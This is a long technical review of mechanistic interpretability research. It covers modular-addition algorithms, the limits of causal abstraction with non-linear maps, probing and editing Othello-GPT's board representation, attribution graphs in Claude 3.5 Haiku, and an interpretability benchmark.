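In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every answer then scores 0, and the pizza algorithm cannot single one out. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs cause more errors. The network reduces these errors by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left, its accuracy was 32.8%.

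### Why a probe for circles cannot tell them apart

Both networks start from the same kind of embedding, so a probe that recovers cos wa and sin wa will succeed on either. Moving the probe to a later layer doesn't help much to distinguish them, because both algorithms eventually produce a vector that points in the direction of w(a+b), and a linear classifier could read the sum from it.

Interchange interventions on these quantities would not separate the algorithms either. Replacing the embedding of 10 with that of 4 should change the answer to "10 + 3" from 1 to 7 whether the network adds angles or finds midpoints. Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the answer, as Muratore and Mathis pointed out, and the two algorithms are meant to give the same answers.

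Zhong and colleagues distinguished the clock and pizza algorithms by testing other predictions. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, its score for the right answer should depend on the distance between a and b. On a scale where 0 means the distance explains all the variation in this score and 1 means it explains none, the network with constant attention scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85. A small change to the embedding of a should also affect a pizza network's scores in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. The similarity between these effects was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the ordinary one. After the researchers isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

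This supports Marr's view that a representation narrows the choice of algorithm without settling it. The researchers could tell the algorithms apart because they had specified both precisely enough to find a measurable difference. Knowing the architecture also helped, since a network that cannot easily multiply its inputs is less likely to use an algorithm that requires multiplication.

Small changes can also affect which algorithm a network learns. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the trained networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. The network with constant attention also had extra circles that it barely used. These gave 16.7% accuracy on their own, compared with 99.7% for the main circles.

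### One algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. One can sometimes use this theorem to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

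A neuron can pick out such a list if its activity rises and falls like a wave. With a modulus of 66, a wave that repeats 11 times treats all multiples of 6 identically. No wave can group numbers this exactly when the modulus is prime. With a modulus of 67, a wave that repeats 11 times responds almost as strongly to 6 as to 0, slightly less to 12, and less again to 18. The paper calls a set of numbers that are close in this sense an approximate coset. Each active neuron in the first layer responds most strongly to one such set that contains the right answer. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different sets, and the right answer gets the highest total because it is in all of them.

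The paper also proves that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, its formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. These results assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, an assumption that the paper's experiments support for both kinds of transformer and for plain MLPs.

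On this account, clocks and pizzas differ like two programs that search a road network, one keeping its list of places to visit in a queue and the other in a linked list. Zhong and colleagues call them two algorithms, while the later paper calls them two implementations of one. The two descriptions are compatible. The more abstract one explains why such different networks need similar numbers of frequencies, and the more detailed one predicts which sums will be hard for a network. But researchers need to decide how much detail an algorithm should include before they can say which one a network uses, and Marr's levels don't specify how much.

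Researchers sometimes disagree about the mechanism itself, not only its details. The same paper describes an earlier proposal that networks trained to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list) use a generalised form of the clock algorithm. Other researchers then reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions, found a different mechanism, and concluded that this refuted the proposal.

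### Structure that depends on how one looks

A network can also seem to lack a simple algorithm because researchers have looked for the wrong structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime rely on only a few frequencies when analysed with waves suited to multiplication. Earlier analysis used waves suited to addition, which made the networks appear to use every frequency at once and suggested a messier method than the one for addition.

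The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. The familiar circle reappears if we arrange the numbers by exponent instead of size, so a probe for a circle ordered by size would have missed it.

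A model does not necessarily use a cyclic algorithm to solve a cyclic task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

### Checking every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually stop once they find one explanation that passes their tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether others would pass too. They trained MLPs on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

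They examined two methods. A researcher can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or start with an algorithm and look for activations that match its variables. Neither method gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the causal test for one network, and a single algorithm could match different subspaces of the network's activations.

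A network for "exactly one of p and q" shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(p + q), h₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1)

The network outputs "true" if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then outputs "true" if only the first condition is met. If we align these two variables with h₁ and h₂, every interchange has the predicted effect. Another algorithm counts the true inputs and outputs "true" if the total is 1. If we align the count with both units together, every interchange again has the predicted effect. So the test does not determine whether the network holds two yes-or-no facts or one number.

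The test rules out some algorithms. One of them checks separately for "p but not q" and "q but not p". The hidden units can't carry these two variables, because they have the same values in both cases.

Much of this ambiguity may be harmless. Someone who wants to predict the network's answers can use either description, and one may leave out detail that the other includes. The ambiguity matters more when the explanations imply different repairs or different behaviour on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues refer to the framework of Vilas and colleagues, under which an explanation must meet several complementary criteria. Stricter requirements of this kind would rule out more explanations. But Méloux and colleagues could search for alternatives exhaustively only because their networks were tiny. Nobody can list all the candidates in a language model, so researchers will not usually know how many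 others would have passed.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Distributed alignment search allows a researcher to rotate a layer's activations before assigning coordinates to the variables of an algorithm. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation, though. Any function would do if it can be reversed exactly. Sutter and colleagues show that if researchers may use any such function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

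1. **The possible inputs can be listed one after another**, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. **No layer loses information**, so different inputs always produce different activations. The small network for "exactly one" breaks this assumption, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.
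3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each answer, some activation at that layer would make the network give it. In theory a language model may be unable to produce some tokens, though this seems rare in practice.
4. **The network is big enough** to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.**

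The theorem covers interventions that insert values the network produces on real inputs, which are the ones that researchers normally use.

The proof encodes the whole input in each coordinate. There are more real numbers than inputs, so each input can have its own number. Suppose the map recodes the activation for input 17 as (17, 17, 17). The first coordinate stands for one variable of the algorithm, the second for another, and the third is spare. Each variable's value can be worked out from its coordinate, since the coordinate identifies the input.

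Replacing the first coordinate with its value from input 42 gives (42, 17, 17). The map must turn this back into an activation, and because no single input produces this combination, the map's designer can choose which activation to use. The designer can tell from the three numbers which intervention took place, and can run the algorithm under that intervention to get its answer. The map then returns an unused activation that makes the network output the same answer. Doing this for every combination and every layer gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

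An unrestricted map can contain a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. It can then reach high accuracy as long as the network keeps its inputs distinct and can give each answer. High accuracy with such a map is therefore no evidence that the network follows the algorithm's steps.

### Results on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map, which assigned variables to whole neurons, to rotated directions, or to the outputs of a reversible neural network. Only the last kind is non-linear.

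The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the relevant variables are mainly in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex maps achieved over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

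One algorithm stored the identity of the first object, and its score stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map scored above 99% on its training data when the researchers trained it on 1,000 examples, but no higher than 55% when they trained it on 1,280,000. The map was probably too small to memorise so many examples.

Another experiment used networks with a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether x₃ matches x₄ and at least one of two other pairs also matches. One algorithm first asks whether the middle pair and the left pair both match, and whether the middle pair and the right pair both match. It answers "true" if either is so. The other asks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether either outer pair does. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use each algorithm and tested for both in the second layer:

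| Algorithm the network learned | Map | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two combined checks | Linear | Near perfect | About 75% |
| Two combined checks | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Middle pair checked separately | Linear | Near perfect | About 65% |
| Middle pair checked separately | Non-linear | Near perfect | Near perfect |

Linear maps favoured the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps barely distinguished between the algorithms. This is good evidence that the choice of map matters, but the test suited linear maps because training had placed each variable in its own set of neurons. A network trained on the task in the usual way might not encode the variables so simply.

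The last experiments tested language models on indirect object identification, the same kind of task as in the 2022 circuit study of GPT-2 Small. In one example, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text stops after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana", who receives the mango. If A and B are the two names in the order they first appear, a complete sentence follows either the pattern ABAB ("Juana gave it to Kristi") or the pattern ABBA ("Kristi gave it to Juana"). The algorithm identifies the pattern and answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. An interchange intervention on the pattern should therefore switch the answer whenever the source text has the other pattern.

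Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps at the middle layer were perfectly or almost perfectly accurate for all four before training, when their weights were random. These models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a complex map scored close to 100% from the start. Linear maps came close to that only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

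### The dispute over powerful probes, repeated

Sutter and colleagues connect this problem to earlier work on probing. A large probe can get a high score by learning the task itself, which is why Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. A large alignment map can get a high interchange score similarly. In both cases, a simple tool may miss information that is present, and researchers may attribute a powerful tool's own computation to the network.

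Swapping activations can avoid this weakness by showing what a network uses, but only if the map leaves the computation to the network. A powerful map is in one respect worse than a powerful probe, because it writes activations back as well as reading them. It can therefore compute the answer itself and insert it where the network will output it.

Researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Some used control tasks, which test how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Others plotted the probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measured how short a description of the labels could be with the probe's help. All three methods could apply to alignment maps, and one group has already used control tasks for this. Sutter and colleagues think that none of them solves the problem, because the right limit on a map's power depends on how networks encode information, which is partly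 what researchers are trying to find out.

### Keeping to linear maps

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Muratore and Mathis do this in their 2026 work on interventions, on the grounds that a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence. The restriction makes most sense if the linear representation hypothesis is true, that is, if networks encode properties as directions or linear subspaces. Linear maps can still help locate some properties that are not linear functions of the activations. One example is a number's angle in the modular addition networks, where a rotation can isolate the plane in which each circle lies.

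Some networks encode variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences. These networks used a vector's direction to encode a symbol and its size to encode the symbol's position, so symbols at different positions shared the same directions. A linear map can't separate symbols stored this way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model, but few researchers have looked for one with methods that could find it.

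Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, u and v. u is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. v is 0 on every real input, but later layers would produce a plural verb if it were positive and a singular one if it were negative. Swapping the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from a plural source (1, 0) into a singular base (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). Because v is now positive, the verb becomes plural, as predicted. Swapping in the other direction gives (0.5, −0.5) and a singular verb. The test succeeds both times, even though neither coordinate carries number to the verb when the network runs normally.

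Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Others replied that the illusions may come from how researchers evaluate the method, and that whether they are errors depends on how one defines a cause. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can imitate a variable by linking features that have no causal connection. In one test, the subject's gender could end up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater for linear maps that were not limited to rotating the activations, but rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map. The paper therefore recommends trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking carefully whether the pathways they find are genuine.

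Sutter and colleagues are sympathetic to linear maps but can't justify them formally. They found it suggestive that the maps' scores rose with the models' performance. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may themselves have learned part of the task.

### Testing on new inputs

Another response is to require that a map still works on inputs unlike those used to train it, because a lookup table has no entries for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. Even complex maps now failed for the model with random weights. For the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well.

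This is the most encouraging result in the exchange, because it separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. The usual precaution of testing on new sentences isn't enough, since the maps for untrained models passed that test in the main experiments, where the names were not new. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of new input matter. It is also unclear whether new names would help them choose between two rival algorithms in a model that has learned the task.

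Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They compare the theorem to arguments that the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about computation in physical objects. If any pairing of an object's states with a program's states is allowed, almost anything can count as running almost any program. Philosophers responded by also requiring the object's causes and effects to match the program's. The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if the translation is unrestricted.

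Geiger and colleagues nonetheless treat such a network as they treated the recoded equality circuit. In their view, it implements the algorithm, because a researcher could use the map to control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies, but the algorithm may not explain the network well. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to manage with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she couldn't, we would conclude that she had not learned the general algorithm. A map built from a table of past cases gives us no basis for a similar prediction about how the network will handle new ones.

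Some evidence suggests that well-chosen maps do support predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers used linear maps to find variables in a model, then predicted how it would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the alteration could be as small as changing Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The variables helped predict the model's behaviour in cases where other methods could fail.

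### Limiting which interventions count

Researchers could instead refuse to count very irregular changes to a network's activations as interventions on a variable. In the proof, a swap is simple in the recoded coordinates but can be very irregular in the activations. Two almost identical combinations of coordinates may lead to completely different activations, chosen only for the answers they produce.

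Requiring each variable to have its own part of the network isn't enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under every intervention doesn't show where any variable is. It therefore requires a separate block of coordinates for each concept, such that intervening on the block amounts to intervening on the concept. But the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof already give each variable its own coordinate, so the restriction has to apply to the recoding that comes before the division into blocks.

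Geiger and colleagues consider two other criteria. The first admits only "natural" ways of dividing up a system, which would require an account of what makes a division natural. The second starts from an independent theory of content and accepts only interventions that change what internal states represent. Choosing between algorithms would then depend partly on work on representation, so an algorithmic explanation could no longer be expected to provide the representational one by itself.

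Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by whether it uses states native to how the network works and learns, because those states are most likely to behave as expected on unfamiliar inputs. Linear maps may be a good approximation for many language models. They expect that the right restrictions on maps could differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

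## Whether probing and circuit analysis work as stages of one investigation

A single test rarely narrows the possible algorithms to one, so researchers usually have to combine several kinds of evidence. One suggestion is to do this in stages: a probe finds a property, an intervention tests whether the network uses it, and circuit analysis identifies the components that compute it and respond to it. We can check this suggestion against investigations that went through several steps, such as the work on a network that learned to play Othello.

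### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if E3 is black, F3 is white and G3 is empty, Black can play G3, and F3 becomes black.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input was a list of squares in the order the players filled them, with no information about the rules or the layout of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5, one of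 the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% at its best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual worry about flexible probes, that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% of squares, so it couldn't work out the board from just any activations that carry information about the moves, though it could still have done part of the computation.

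Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose one square, such as F3, and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported a different state for it:

x′ = x − α · (gradient of the probe's error with respect to x)

Here the probe stays fixed, its error is measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of each adjustment. They made this change at the latest move, from layer 4 onward, because later layers would otherwise still receive information about the original board. If the network uses the board, changing F3 from white to black should stop it from predicting G3, unless another line makes that move legal.

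For a board with N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 test cases, editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions followed the edited board even in positions unlike any in its training data.

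This was already strong evidence that the network both encoded and used the board state. But a non-linear probe provided no simple direction to look for in the weights, so researchers had difficulty telling which components computed the board state.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. With the old labels, a linear probe had reached 75.0% and a non-linear one 98.7%.

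A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let b be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then:

colour = m × b, where 1 means black and −1 means white

A linear probe cannot multiply two quantities that the network encodes separately, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The earlier probe had probably recovered "mine" or "yours" and then converted it to a colour. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that detected only whether a square was occupied and guessed the colour would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, which is close to what the linear probes scored with the old labels.

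The worry about flexible probes was therefore partly right. The activations encoded the board, but the probe itself added a step that made the encoding look more complicated than it was.

The new directions also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors.

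Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components, a linear probe's reading is also a sum, and researchers can calculate each component's contribution. Nanda and colleagues used this to trace how the network determines that a square is empty. In the first layer, attention heads copy earlier moves to the current position. For each square, the researchers compared the probe's direction for "empty" with what the heads write when someone has played there. The average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The same probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

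Some of the heads attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This pattern supports the new labels independently of the probe scores. Someone who had studied these heads first might have thought of "mine" and "yours" before training a probe.

### How the network computes and uses the board

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a natural division of labour in which many early circuits compute a single representation of the board and many later circuits each use it. This would suit a staged investigation, because once researchers had found this representation, they could study the two groups of circuits separately.

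The division was only approximate. From about the middle of the game, the full set of legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. This held even when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked after move 30, reducing errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that simple early rules produce a first answer that later layers refine using the board.

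*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly describes several layers as building the board and using it at the same time. A probe can read the board from one layer, but controlling the predictions may require editing several.

Othello-GPT also can't easily compute the board as a person would, by updating it after every move. Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this information changes its predictions. But it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't apply every move's flips in turn and must use some other procedure.

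Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for part of the answer in single neurons. Two of these researchers had belonged to a team that in 2024 found a neuron that follows a local rule. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct it. The 2024 team's best guess was that the network relies on many such rules, although they couldn't exclude a compact algorithm working alongside them.

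Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation by asking up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions concerned whether a square was "mine", "yours" or empty, which move came last, and which discs it flipped. A typical rule for a later neuron might be:

G3 is empty AND F3 is yours AND E3 is mine

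This is one pattern that makes G3 legal. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons or fixing them at their average activation made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

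A narrower test compared different reasons for the same move. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that would make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set to zero the neurons associated with one of them and measured the probability of the move in positions where only one pattern applied:

| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Pattern linked to the removed neurons | Other pattern |
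|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The removed neurons clearly mattered more for their own pattern. But in over 70% of those cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so something else must also support it. Singh and colleagues say they are missing other mechanisms, and cite Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Singh and colleagues' trees are not designed to find those circuits.

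They also tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. After layer 5, they removed the two directions that a probe used for each square and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than choosing among three labels at random. The model evidently has no second linear copy at that layer, unlike BERT, which stores syntactic information redundantly, though this doesn't rule out a non-linear copy.

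Othello-GPT is the best support here for working in stages. Nanda and colleagues needed the linear representation of the board to compare its directions with what the attention heads write, and Singh and colleagues built their decision trees from the same "mine" and "yours" labels. But researchers also revisited earlier stages. They redescribed a representation that an intervention had already confirmed, evidence about attention heads supported the new description, and ablations showed that the account of the neurons was incomplete.

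### Finding features and links together

Othello has a small set of obvious properties to probe for, but in most language tasks researchers don't know which intermediate properties to expect. Anthropic's attribution graphs address this by using one method to identify both possible representations and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

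They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features that are rarely active. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts what an MLP will output from what the MLP receives, so its features describe steps of computation as well as representations. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

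ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Training makes the imitation ŷ^ℓ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and nobody specified in advance what any of them should represent.

To explain the model's answer to one prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with these features. They keep the attention weights the model used on that prompt and add an error term wherever the features' output differs from the MLPs' output. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt. Its active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs become the nodes of a graph.

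The researchers then calculate the links. If a_s is the activation of a source feature s, its contribution to a target feature t is:

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} measures how strongly the output of s, carried along the residual stream and through the attention heads, matches the direction that t reads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same target. Their contributions are 2 and 1.2, so together they supply 3.2 of the target's input. With the attention weights fixed, every feature's contribution adds up in this way before the target applies its threshold.

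These numbers are invented, but the features come from a real case. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They removed the least influential nodes and links, read examples of text that activated each remaining feature, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. The main paths were:

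1. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features.
2. "Capital" features activated "say a capital" features.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin".

The model also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". It seems to have combined this shortcut with two-step reasoning, in which it first finds the state and then its capital.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model answer with something other than a capital.

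Their most informative test replaced Texas with California. They found the "California" features by analysing a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers could adjust the strength of the change. Some other replacements that were not US states needed a stronger change.

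A probe could also have found the representation of Texas, but only if someone had thought to look for it. Lindsey and colleagues argue that coming up with the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test it afterwards. This puts probing after circuit analysis, the reverse of the order in the work on Othello.

Their study of poetry shows how exploration can suggest a hypothesis. When Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. Changing the features at the line break affected the last word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Someone who looked for a plan only just before "rabbit" would have missed it.

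### What the graphs leave out

Even here, representation and mechanism remain partly separate. The researchers train the features before tracing any links and label each one partly from the texts in which it is active, so the labels can be wrong. In work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature represented a sum ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all the possible problems, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature represented a combination of inputs that gives a 5 rather than the 5 itself, so correcting the label also changed the account of the steps.

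The most serious gap is that the links show what information attention heads carried, but not why the heads attended where they did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show the central step of induction, which is that the heads attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it.

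The imitation is also imperfect. In a smaller, 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with features gave the same top prediction on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded prompts the model found easy. Adding error terms corrects the output on a particular prompt, but researchers can't interpret those terms or trace where they came from. In one disguised request for malware, error terms made up almost all the nodes in the disguised part, so researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

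A replacement model can match the original exactly on one prompt without using the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in the replacement model and made matching changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Tests of the final answer are more convincing than tests of nearby features, partly because the way the researchers hold earlier activations fixed guarantees some of the predicted effects.

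Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small part of what the model does. The Texas experiment is good evidence for one path in one prompt, but these results don't justify treating attribution graphs as a general replacement for the slower stages.

### A benchmark with separate tracks

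Case studies can't show which methods are most reliable overall. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks in two tracks. The circuit track compares how well methods locate the components and connections that matter most for a task. The causal variable track compares how well they locate the features in an activation that carry a chosen variable, such as the position of the right answer.

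Different kinds of method did best on each track:

- **Circuits.** The best methods estimated each connection's effect from gradients, which is cheaper than patching each one, or trained a mask that determines which connections to keep.
- **Causal variables.** Distributed alignment search did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

The second result shows that features learned without a hypothesis may not match the variable a researcher wants. It does not directly contradict the work on attribution graphs, which used transcoders and grouped their features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this mismatch when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active for all of them, although "the model is about to say 'during'" would be a natural variable. Distributed alignment search starts from the chosen variable,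 which helps explain its advantage on a test that specifies one.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a later competition that extended the benchmark. They report that three teams tried eight methods for finding circuits and that combining methods brought notable gains. One of these teams, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored each connection with several methods and combined the scores, for example by taking the average or the highest. Another team improved results on the causal variable track with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Higher scores from non-linear maps need some caution, because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

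Separate tracks allow fair comparisons between methods, but they don't test the stages view. A method can find important connections without determining what information they carry, or find a variable without tracing how the network computes it. A direct test would give one group of researchers the causal variables before they looked for a circuit, give another group the circuit before they looked for the variables, and compare how well each group could predict the effects of new interventions.

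### Three orders of work

Researchers have begun from each of three places, and each starting point comes with its own idea of what would complete an explanation:

| Starting point | Example | What researchers need first | When the explanation is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | The board in Othello-GPT | Labels for the properties | They know which properties the network uses and which components write and read them |
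| Hypothesised algorithm | The equality task | A precise set of variables and steps | Interventions on every variable have the predicted effects, including on new inputs |
| Components | The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b | A behaviour and a way to measure it | The components account for the behaviour, and each has a tested role |

Starting with properties works best when the task suggests which ones to look for, as a board game does, but the network may not use the obvious labels. Black and white correctly describe the discs, and a non-linear probe for them even supported successful interventions, but it did not reveal the simpler encoding that made circuit analysis easier.

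A hypothesised algorithm gives the most precise predictions, but it also determines which variables researchers search for. They may therefore never notice a mechanism they hadn't imagined, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Even if the hypothesis passes the test, the network could still be using a different algorithm.

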